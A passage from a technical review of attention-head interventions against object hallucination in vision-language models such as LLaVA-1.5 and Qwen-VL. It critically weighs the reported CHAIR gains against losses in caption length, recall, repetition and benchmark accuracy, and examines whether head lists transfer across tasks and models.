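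Caption errors can come from the image tokens themselves, as when LLaVA mistook papayas for apples and oranges, and amplifying attention to those tokens cannot correct such errors. It may still help with other errors by reducing the influence of the text. But Zohrabi and colleagues found no clear shortage of image attention specific to hallucinated words once they controlled for position and first mention, so amplification isn't correcting such a shortage.

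The swap test also contains only cases in which the earlier text is wrong, so any change that makes the model rely less on text should improve the score. Vankadaru and DuTell tested another intervention, which added to the image tokens a direction based on the model's text-only answer. It raised accuracy by 2.9 to 13.6 points on conflicting items, but lowered it by 2.9 to 11.8 points on items where the text-only answer was right. Doubling image attention with the original image still in place would show whether the 18.2-point gain comes with a similar loss when the earlier text is right.

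## What the interventions cost

An intervention can lower CHAIR by making the captions worse. In *AdaIAT*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the text it had already written. When they did this in layers 5 to 31, CHAIRs fell from 49.0 to 1.1, but F1 also fell, from 77.9 to 30.3, and distinct words as a share of all words fell from 60% to under 4%.

Most costs are less obvious, and CHAIR misses all of them.

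| Cost | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Shorter captions | Average number of words or tokens |
| Fewer real objects | Object recall on COCO, Cover on AMBER |
| Repetition | Share of different words or word pairs, longest repeated passage |
| Broken or unnatural sentences | Similarity to human-written captions, ratings by people or another model |
| Lower accuracy on ordinary questions | General benchmarks such as MME, MMBench and MMStar |
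| Slower generation | Tokens per second |

### An adapter and a penalty for 32 heads

Sandhu and colleagues measured several of these drawbacks for their own method. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 200 COCO images and ranked its 1,024 heads by how much their image attention dropped at hallucinated object words compared with correct ones. They then switched off heads one at a time, including some outside the shortlist, and kept the 32 with the largest effect on the log probability of hallucinated words. These heads span 19 layers. Unlike the contrastive influence score, this test does not subtract a head's effect on correct words, so some of the 32 heads may support object words in general.

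The first intervention is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes only the queries, keys and values of these heads. Sandhu and colleagues trained it on pairs of captions, where the preferred caption was written by a human for COCO and the rejected one was the model's own hallucinated caption. They acknowledge that the adapter also learns to shorten captions, because the human ones are shorter.

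The second intervention is a penalty that applies while the model writes. At each step t, it averages image attention over the set H of 32 heads and lowers the score ℓ of every object word v if the average is below a threshold θ:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{h\in H}\text{image attention}_h,\qquad \ell_v\leftarrow\ell_v+\lambda\min(0,\;g_t-\theta)$$

The main experiments set θ to 0.08 and λ to 10. If the heads put 0.03 of their attention on the image, the score of every object word drops by 10 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.5, which makes each one about 39% less likely relative to non-object words. Because the penalty is the same for "oven" and "refrigerator", it makes the model less likely to name any object at that point but cannot favour the one that is really there.

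Sandhu and colleagues tested both interventions on 400 new images.

| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.370 | 0.156 | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 0.265 | 0.104 | 27.6 |
| Penalty | 0.310 | 0.141 | 62.1 |
| Both | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |

With both interventions, CHAIRs fell by 38%, but the captions were less than half as long and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. If precision is one minus CHAIRi, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.79. The penalty alone did not shorten the captions, but its effect on CHAIRi was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

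### How much of the gain comes from shorter captions

The table compares the unmodified model with the full method. Sandhu and colleagues gave both versions the same token limit to reduce the influence of length.

| Token limit | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.280 → 0.215 | 0.107 → 0.091 | 49.5 → 27.9 |
| 80 | 0.365 → 0.230 | 0.138 → 0.096 | 60.8 → 29.6 |
| 128 | 0.513 → 0.215 | 0.179 → 0.092 | 84.2 → 43.7 |

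The reduction in CHAIRs grew from 23% with a limit of 64 tokens to 58% with a limit of 128. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the method does more than avoid the errors that come with a higher limit. But even under the same limit, the modified model's captions were little more than half as long as the unmodified model's.

A fairer comparison uses captions of similar length, such as the modified model's at the 128-token limit (43.7 words) and the unmodified model's at the 64-token limit (49.5 words). In that comparison, CHAIRs is 23% lower with the method and CHAIRi is 14% lower. The modified model's CHAIRi of 0.092 is within the unmodified model's 95% confidence interval (0.086 to 0.127). Most of the 58% reduction therefore seems to come from shorter captions, though the method may have a smaller benefit of its own.

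The results at different token limits are also hard to reconcile. When the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens, the modified model's captions grew by 14 words, yet its CHAIRs fell. As with AFIP's results, this should not happen under greedy decoding, so the runs probably differed in some other setting.

Training a model to stop sooner can lower CHAIR even more. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) tested EOS, a training method that makes it easier for a model to end its answer. In PaliGemma-3B, it cut the average caption length from 100.7 to 42.2 and CHAIRs from 51.0 to 15.8, but recall fell from 76.3% to 56.1%.

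The best evidence that the choice of heads mattered in the 32-head study is a control on 200 other images. The adapter for the selected heads reached a CHAIRs of 0.100, while an adapter trained the same way for layer-matched random heads reached 0.400, no better than the unmodified model. But Sandhu and colleagues compared only CHAIR in this control, not caption length. If the random-head adapter left the captions long, the selected heads may be the ones through which training can most easily shorten captions.

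They also tested two methods that need no training, SPIN and Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD). VCD compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a noisy copy. Neither method consistently reduced hallucination. SPIN raised CHAIRs from 0.280 to 0.303 at the 64-token limit and lowered it from 0.513 to 0.475 at 128. VCD raised CHAIRi at all three token limits.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) found that SPIN lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 47.8 to 43.2 but raised its CHAIRi from 13.0 to 14.4. Recall fell from 78.9% to 73.7%. SPIN's developers had reported much larger gains for the same model, but SPIN's settings matter a lot. Jana, Mittal and Singh suppressed 20% of the heads in each layer, whereas SPIN's developers had suppressed 5% in this model.

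### Fewer real objects, even in longer captions

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods in three 7B models. The two most relevant here are CAAC, which adjusts attention to image tokens, and AFTER, which changes the outputs of 64 selected heads. The table shows their results on 500 COCO images.

| Model | Version | CHAIRs | Recall | Tokens per caption |
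|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unmodified | 46.6 | 79.6% | 88 |
| | CAAC | 38.2 | 74.4% | 78 |
| | AFTER | 39.6 | 76.5% | 97 |
| InstructBLIP | Unmodified | 50.8 | 75.7% | 102 |
| | CAAC | 38.6 | 72.8% | 94 |
| | AFTER | 30.6 | 69.4% | 98 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Unmodified | 33.0 | 64.7% | 173 |
| | CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8% | 152 |
| | AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9% | 216 |

AFTER made LLaVA-NeXT's captions 25% longer, but they named fewer of the objects in the images. Measuring only caption length would not have revealed this loss.

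The other methods mostly showed the same trade-off. CHAIRs and recall correlated at 0.73 across the seven versions of LLaVA-NeXT. VCD raised both, so it is a poor way to reduce hallucination but may be useful for getting fuller captions.

Some interventions reduce hallucination without lowering coverage or recall. On AMBER, AFTER slightly lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 31.3% to 30.3%, and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. In their developers' tests, IRI and causal route gating also lowered CHAIR without reducing recall.

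### Repetition

Zohrabi and colleagues compared 500 greedy captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without an attention intervention, which they do not name. One of their measures is the share of word pairs, or more precisely token pairs, that repeat an earlier pair in the same caption:

$$\text{repeated share}=\frac{\sum_g \max(0,\,c(g)-1)}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

Here c(g) is the number of times pair g occurs. "A cup and a cup" contains four pairs, one of which repeats "a cup", so its repeated share is 1/4.

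| Measure, average per caption | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| Repeated share of pairs | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Longest repeated passage, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

In one example, the modified model described a pan of rice and broccoli and then wrote "rice pilaf with rice" over and over. A handful of captions like this could account for the whole increase in the longest repeated passage, but not for the increase in repeated pairs. A caption's share of repeated pairs can rise by at most 100 points, so an average rise of 6 points means at least 30 of the 500 captions became more repetitive.

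Zhong and colleagues found the same problem with PAI and with Jiang and colleagues' heads-guided method. They measured Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Model | Version | CHAIRs | F1 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unmodified | 49.0 | 77.9 | 0.60 |
| | PAI | 31.8 | 77.7 | 0.50 |
| | Heads-guided | 31.4 | 78.3 | 0.50 |
| | AdaIAT | 31.4 | 79.4 | 0.60 |
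| Janus-Pro-7B | Unmodified | 25.8 | 76.8 | 0.62 |
| | PAI | 20.4 | 76.1 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unmodified | 33.6 | 76.5 | 0.65 |
| | PAI | 32.0 | 74.7 | 0.64 |

In LLaVA-1.5, both methods made the captions more repetitive while F1 hardly changed, so captions can be repetitive even when F1 is good. On a separate set of 400 images with detailed human captions, PAI also lowered BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference, from 59.5 to 56.8. The newer models lost much less variety, but PAI barely reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL.

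Zhong and colleagues think that amplifying attention to the image makes a model lose track of what it has already written. Their method, AdaIAT, therefore raises attention to the model's earlier text whenever it falls below a threshold. This lowers the image's share of attention, yet AdaIAT reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 as much as PAI did. AD-HH does nearly the opposite, cutting attention to text in 20 heads, and also reduces hallucination. The two methods act on different heads, but their results make it hard to argue that hallucination comes simply from too much attention to text.

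### Ordinary questions and speed

Jana and colleagues tested PAI and SPIN on four general benchmarks. MME tests perception and reasoning, MMBench is multiple-choice, and MMMU requires specialist knowledge. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o scoring the answers.

| Model | Version | MME | MMBench | MMMU | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unmodified | 1866 | 72.7 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
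| | PAI | 1775 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 54.5 |
| | SPIN | 1768 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Unmodified | 1808 | 75.3 | 36.8 | 65.5 |
| | PAI | 1923 | 75.5 | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| | SPIN | 1824 | 74.2 | 36.8 | 50.5 |

MMBench and MMMU scores changed by about a point at most. MME scores fell in one model and rose in the other. On LLaVA-Bench, both methods lowered the score in both models, as did the three other methods that Jana and colleagues tested, including their own. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the consistency of the drops suggests that the methods harm open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones.

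Other tests of amplification also gave mixed results. *Through the Magnifying Glass* (2025) reports that PAI raised the score on MME's object-related perception questions from 630 to 648 but lowered the reasoning score from 358 to 354. *Focus Matters* (2026), which changes the image encoder instead of the language model's heads, found broadly similar MME results with and without its intervention.

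A small change in overall accuracy can hide a large change in how often a model says "yes". In the POPE results from Jana and colleagues, PAI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random split from 86.3% to 89.0% but lowered it on the adversarial split from 83.6% to 78.4%. If half of the adversarial questions are about objects in the image, the accuracy and F1 scores imply the following:

| Adversarial split | Real objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
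|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75% | 8% |
| PAI | 91% | 34% |

PAI made the model recognise more of the objects in the image, but also report many more that weren't there. Amplifying attention to the image may not be the cause, because PAI also compares the model's prediction with one made without the image. VDD-None, which only makes this comparison, produced nearly the same shift.

MMStar is a harder test because its 1,500 multiple-choice questions are meant to be unanswerable without the image. Fazli and colleagues found that each of the six methods raised the overall score in at most one of the three models. Accuracy on fine details of the image fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model.

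The evidence does not fully support their description of this as systematic damage. Each category has only 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and all 18 combinations use the same questions. The unmodified models were right only 32% to 34% of the time overall, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. MACI, which switches heads off only when it detects a conflict, lowered accuracy on neutral questions by about two points on average.

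Speed depends mainly on whether a method runs the model more than once per word. Jana and colleagues found that methods that run it twice, such as PAI and VCD, roughly halved the speed of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their own method, which corrects the hidden state when the attention scores of image tokens are low, kept 80% of the original speed.

### Choosing or editing captions instead

Zohrabi and colleagues argue that changing the model's attention is unnecessary. They use their detector, HaloProbe, in two ways that leave the model unchanged.

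In the first, the model writes five possible continuations of 20 tokens each. HaloProbe scores them, and the model continues from the one with the lowest score:

$$S=n_{\text{hal}}+p_{\text{hal}}-\beta\,(n_{\text{corr}}+p_{\text{corr}})$$

The two n terms count the objects that HaloProbe classifies as hallucinated and correct. The p terms add its confidence in those classifications, mainly to break ties. With β = 0.1, avoiding one hallucinated object counts as much as naming ten correct ones.

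In the second, the model writes a caption as usual and HaloProbe marks objects that may be hallucinated. GPT-5 then removes those objects from the caption and repairs the sentences. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with recall derived from F1 and CHAIRi.

| Decoding | Version | CHAIRs | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Unmodified | 52.0 | 74.6 | 67% |
| | PAI | 33.5 | 75.8 | 65% |
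| | HaloProbe chooses | 25.2 | 76.1 | 64% |
| Greedy | Unmodified | 51.6 | 75.1 | 67% |
| | PAI | 34.5 | 76.0 | 65% |
| | Heads-guided | 25.0 | 76.1 | 64% |
| | HaloProbe marks, GPT-5 edits | 17.6 | 75.2 | 62% |

Choosing between continuations clearly beat PAI. It did no better than the heads-guided method on CHAIRs or F1, although the heads-guided scores come from that method's original paper and a different sample of images. Because the model still generates every word normally, choosing should avoid the repetition that attention interventions cause. Zohrabi and colleagues support this with example captions rather than the repetition measures they applied to the intervention.

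Editing reduced hallucination the most, but recall fell by about five points. GPT-5 may only delete objects, so the drop means it also deleted some real ones. In one example, it removed the last three of five sentences about a kitchen counter, so the description mentioned only the laptops on it. Editing also lowered CHAIRs in newer models, from 24.8 to 12.2 in Qwen3-VL and from 31.6 to 16.6 in InternVL3.5, with no loss of F1.

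The compute needed for choosing grows with the number of continuations, and editing requires a call to a second model. Both approaches also need labelled captions from the model in question to train the detector.

### Training on words that depend on the image

If models hallucinate because they rely too little on the image, training them more heavily on words that depend on it should help. Shen and colleagues tested this by comparing each training word's probability with the clean image v and with a very noisy copy v*:

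$$d(y_t)=\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t},v)-p(y_t\mid y_{<t},v^*)}{\max\big[p(y_t\mid y_{<t},v),\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t},v^*)\big]}$$

A word whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the image becomes noisy has a d of 0.75. Words with a d of at least 0.25 are "image-positive", and words with a d below −0.25, which become more likely without a clear image, are "image-negative". Shen and colleagues then changed the training loss to give more weight to one kind or the other.

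| Model and training data | CHAIRs: ordinary / image-positive / image-negative | Recall: ordinary / image-positive / image-negative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.2 / 56.8 / 51.2 | 78.3% / 78.6% / 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 150,000 instructions | 57.0 / 52.2 / 48.8 | 78.7% / 79.3% / 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 descriptions | 54.6 / 52.4 / 51.0 | 77.3% / 77.8% / 76.6% |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 descriptions | 51.0 / 52.8 / 47.8 | 76.3% / 79.1% / 74.4% |
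| Bunny-8B, 71,000 descriptions | 44.4 / 44.0 / 40.4 | 74.4% / 75.9% / 73.5% |

They conclude that stressing image-positive words improves recognition but increases hallucination. Recall rose in all five set-ups, but hallucination, as measured by CHAIRs, rose in only two. Stressing image-negative words lowered CHAIRs in all five set-ups and recall in four.

Each result comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs may be large. When Shen and colleagues removed a random 10% of the 150,000 instructions, CHAIRs fell from 57.0 to 52.8, a bigger change than either of the two increases. The consistent results are therefore more convincing than any single one. They suggest that making a model rely more on the image helps it name real objects but does not reliably stop it from inventing others.

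### What a fair trial reports

A trial should report CHAIRs, CHAIRi, object recall, length and a measure of repetition for the same set of captions. It should also report results on a benchmark with open-ended answers, separate error rates for present and absent objects in yes/no questions, and speed on the same hardware.

These measures are most useful when reported at several intervention strengths, because two methods can then be compared at equal recall. Cutting the unmodified model's captions to the same average length would show how much improvement can come from shortening alone. For methods that involve training, the random-head control needs all the same measures, because its CHAIR score alone cannot show whether the selected heads improve the captions or only shorten them.

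## Whether the same heads are found across prompts, tasks and models

Most lists of heads come from one model, one kind of image and one kind of question. Researchers might find the same heads with new images but different ones with a new prompt or task. Another model might have similar heads at the same depth or at a different one. Even at the same depth, switching them off might have a different effect.

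### How much the list depends on the search

Kadir and Sonntag tested several of these changes in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the 12 searches for heads that they had also used for masking and steering, counting how many of the top 100 heads two searches shared.

| What differs between the two searches | Heads in common, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of images | – | 96–99 |
| The collection of images (comics or COCO photographs) | 84 | 78–91 |
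| The question (about a position or an object) | 55 | 35–79 |
| The tokens at which attention is measured | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads from this model's 1,152 would share about nine, so even the lowest of these numbers is far above chance. Switching between photographs and comic panels, which look very different, mattered much less than changing the question.

The wide ranges in the last two rows mostly come from searches that measured attention at the last token of the prompt. At that token, the two kinds of question had only 35 to 37 heads in common, compared with 73 to 79 at the question's own tokens. Searches at the question and at the answer had 70 to 79 heads in common, but a search at the last token had only 36 to 51 in common with either.

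The heads that researchers find therefore depend partly on the method. The score counts attention only from the chosen tokens, so a head that attends to the truck in the image while the model processes the word "truck" can score highly at the question's tokens and near zero at the last token. A search that scores only the last token would then miss this head, even though a search over the question's tokens would find it in the same model.

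Short lists of top heads are less stable than long ones. When Kadir and Sonntag asked about objects and measured attention at the question, comics and photographs had the same top head and shared 85 of their top 100. But among the top three to eight heads, overlap fell to about a third. Many methods use only a handful of heads, so their lists may depend more on the images than the overlap in the top 100 suggests.

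Overlap counts also need a comparison with chance. In seven other models, the top 100 gaze heads and the top 100 visual retrieval heads had 25 to 86 heads in common. However, a random set of 100 heads shared as many as 76 with the gaze list and 78 with the visual retrieval list. We would expect that much overlap in a model with only about 130 heads to choose from, because any two sets of 100 must overlap heavily.

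Lists of heads identified by intervention can also be stable when the data change but the method does not. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their analysis 25 times, leaving out a fifth of the examples each time, and found exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of the repetitions.

### Whether the heads carry over between tasks

*Head Pursuit* selects heads by what they contribute to the output, rather than by where they attend. It approximates each head's outputs with a small number of word directions:

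$$H\approx WD$$

Each row of H is the head's output for one image, averaged over the image tokens. The rows of D are the vectors that the model uses to score words, such as the names of the classes in a dataset, and W contains the weight of each word's vector in the approximation. A head ranks higher when these words account for more of the variation in its output.

The researchers tested the selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B on six image classification datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, textures and two kinds of aerial or satellite images. They inverted the heads by reversing the sign of their outputs, which changes the layer's sum twice as much as removing the heads would. Inverting 32 selected heads sharply reduced accuracy on all six datasets. Inverting 32 layer-matched random heads, in ten draws, reduced it much less or not at all. Results were similar with 16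 selected heads, except that accuracy on textures barely fell.

To compare the heads for different datasets, they used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads two sets share by the number in either set:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two sets of 16 heads that share eight have a similarity of 8/24, or 0.33. The sets were most similar for related datasets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. Inverting the heads selected for one dataset also did more harm on related datasets. Inverting the heads for digits even reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers.

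Some of the overlap follows from the method. Both digit datasets have the same ten classes, so the search looks for heads that express the same ten words. The loss of accuracy on other datasets is better evidence that the datasets share heads, because the word list does not determine whether the model needs those heads. This loss also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 uses similar heads for objects with similar meanings.

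Heads can also be specific to a kind of word. Inverting 16 heads selected for colour words removed nearly all of those words from LLaVA-NeXT's captions, while a measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. A list of heads found using object names may therefore miss the heads that matter for colours.

*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* looked for heads that specialise in steps of reasoning. The researchers divided 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones and assigned each to one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing arithmetic. They then trained a classifier on each head's output to tell one function from the others.

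In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads gave a classifier accuracy above 90% for any function. The maps of important heads for different functions mostly had low correlations with each other, although 18% of the specialised heads served more than one function. Each classifier also received the average output of the head's layer, so high accuracy may partly reflect the layer rather than the head.

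In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, these maps also changed noticeably when the researchers left the main question or the earlier steps out of the prompt. Training the classifiers from different random starting weights produced almost identical maps, but that only shows that the training was reliable.

Tasks that require the same operation can share many more heads. In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend from the question to the part of the input that contains the answer. They tested photographs, videos, document pages and long documents, using essentially the same score that Kadir and Sonntag used to measure attention at the question's tokens.

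In Qwen3-VL-4B, the rank correlations between the four datasets were 0.79 to 0.92. Correlations over all heads can be high just because most heads never attend to the relevant region, so the top of the ranking is more informative. About 30 heads were in the top 5% on all four datasets. If the rankings were unrelated, a given head would have a 1 in 160,000 chance (0.05⁴) of being in the top 5% on all four.

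Many of the same heads therefore seem to help find the relevant region in both photographs and documents. This is weaker evidence that hallucination heads are shared across tasks. In the AllPath experiments, the ranking of heads by their effect on correct and hallucinated words was very different for yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

### Comparing heads between models

Researchers can't compare models by head number, because the numbers are arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the parameters of two heads leaves the sum unchanged. Head 24 of layer 14 in one model has no natural counterpart in a model trained separately.

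Models fine-tuned from the same language model are an exception, since they start with the same heads in the same places. This is probably why LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share several of the heads that pass on a false number.

To compare heads across models, researchers look at how deep the heads are and how concentrated their effect is. Sun, Qiu and colleagues found core heads mostly in layers 13 to 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B (roughly 36% to 67% of the way through the model). In the 32B version, the core heads formed a compact block at about layers 44 to 56 of 64 (roughly 69% to 88%). Relative depth is only a rough guide to where these heads are, even within one model family.

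The core heads were more spread out in LLaVA-OneVision, and in InternVL3.5 they extended through nearly the whole network. Sun, Qiu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the image encoders and in training. Because the models differ in several of these ways, the comparison can't show which difference matters.

They also argue that the language model does not determine the layout, because Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both use a Qwen model. But Qwen models from different generations don't start from the same weights.

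### Ten heads for returning to the image

In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They studied "visual revisits", moments in long reasoning when a model's attention returns to the image. They identified these by comparing image attention at each token with its average over the previous 16 tokens. Blocking attention to the image at the strongest revisits lowered accuracy on HallusionBench by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points when it was blocked at random other moments.

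They then calculated how much of the image attention at these moments came from each head:

$$C_h=\underset{\text{revisits}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\text{image attention}_h}{\sum_{h'}\text{image attention}_{h'}}$$

They report that the top ten heads carried at least 53% of this signal in every model and clustered in the middle third of the layers, with a median relative depth of 0.43 to 0.50.

The 53% probably describes models after RECAP training, which gives more credit to reasoning steps that return to the image. The paper reports that the top ten heads carried 34% of the signal before this training and 54% after it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised the share only to 38%. Training, as well as architecture, therefore affects how concentrated the signal is.

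Even 53% is surprisingly high if the sum covers every head. A head's image attention can't exceed 1, so ten heads can total at most 10. For ten heads to have 53% of the total in a model with 800 to 900 heads, the others would have to average no more than about 0.01. In Qwen3-VL-8B, random sets of heads averaged about 0.05 at the end of a prompt. The difference could arise because image attention falls during long reasoning, but the sum may also cover only some of the layers.

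This analysis also favors the middle layers, because Kang, Luo and colleagues detect revisits from attention in the middle third of layers and so select moments when heads in those layers attend to the image unusually strongly. A head that always attends to the image can also score highly, even if its attention does not rise during a revisit.

Within each model, the ranking of heads was fairly stable, with a correlation of at least 0.74 between separately trained versions. Kang, Luo and colleagues also report that the heads have similar positions within their layers in all three models, between 0.1 and 0.5 of the way through the layer's numbering. But their list for Qwen2.5-VL-7B includes heads 19, 21 and 22 of 28, which are outside that range. The similar depths are more meaningful, but all three models use language models from the Qwen family, so they are not independent cases.

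### Why the reported depths differ

| Study | What it measured | Model | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Difference in image attention between real and hallucinated words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers 5–18 |
| Kang, Kim and colleagues | Compact attention to a described object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layer 14, for the best two heads |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Highest image attention at object words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layers 20–27 |
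| Yang, Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a head on hallucinated words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Middle to deep layers |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Effect on answers from knowledge | Five models | Mostly the second half |
| Kang, Luo and colleagues | Share of image attention during revisits | Three models | Layers 11–17, for the top ten heads |

The first four rows all describe LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their disagreement can't come from differences between models. The layers with the most image attention may not be the layers where image attention differs most between real and hallucinated words.

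The studies also measured attention at different moments. Localization heads attend to an object while the model reads a phrase that describes it, before the model writes anything. The high attention in layers 20 to 27 occurs when the model writes the object's name.

The heads that attend most to the image and the heads that most affect the output can also be at different depths. Much of the relevant information has moved out of the image tokens by the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a head there can influence the choice of word without reading the image. This could explain why many heads with a strong effect on hallucinated words are in later layers than the best localization heads.

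The dual-pathway study is the least comparable with the others because it did not test single heads. It reports hallucination components in early layers and near the two ends of the network. When the image is noisy, restoring an early component can repair the input to many later ones, which may make early layers look more important.

### Whether an intervention has the same effect in another model

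A search can find heads that appear to have the same function in two models, but switching them off may affect only one of the models. In the study of functional roles, for example, the researchers masked the heads for recognising objects and scenes on OK-VQA, a benchmark of image questions that require outside knowledge, and the heads for mathematical reasoning on Clevr-Math, which has arithmetic questions about simple rendered scenes. They used 200 questions from each.

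| Model | OK-VQA accuracy | Clevr-Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

The researchers describe this as a significant drop across all models, but accuracy collapsed in only three of the twelve cases. The same procedure made Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost useless on OK-VQA and had no effect on the 7B version. The larger model may have other heads that can perform the same function. The classifiers may also have found heads that the model doesn't need, even though their outputs reveal which function it is performing. Three of the models showed little or no drop on Clevr-Math, but these results are less informative because the models answered few questions correctly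 to begin with.

Interventions against hallucination also vary between models. AD-HH worked much better in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in five other models, even with a new list of heads for each of those five. PAI needed different strengths in different models.

### What to repeat for each model

Anyone applying one of these methods to a new model should therefore search for the heads again, even if the model belongs to the same family. They should also choose the number of heads, the layer range and the intervention strength again, using images that aren't in the final test. If the new model started from the same weights as the old one, the old list of heads is a sensible first guess.

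Within one model, a list of heads found on one collection of images will probably be mostly valid for another, if the list is long and the question stays the same. A new question format or a different kind of error requires a new search, though Park and colleagues needed only a handful of examples to find heads that locate objects.

The search procedure carries over to new models more reliably than the list of heads it produces. In most of the models studied, it finds a small share of heads with a disproportionate role, often in the middle or later layers. Researchers can look there first, but they still have to test whether changing those heads reduces hallucination in the new model.
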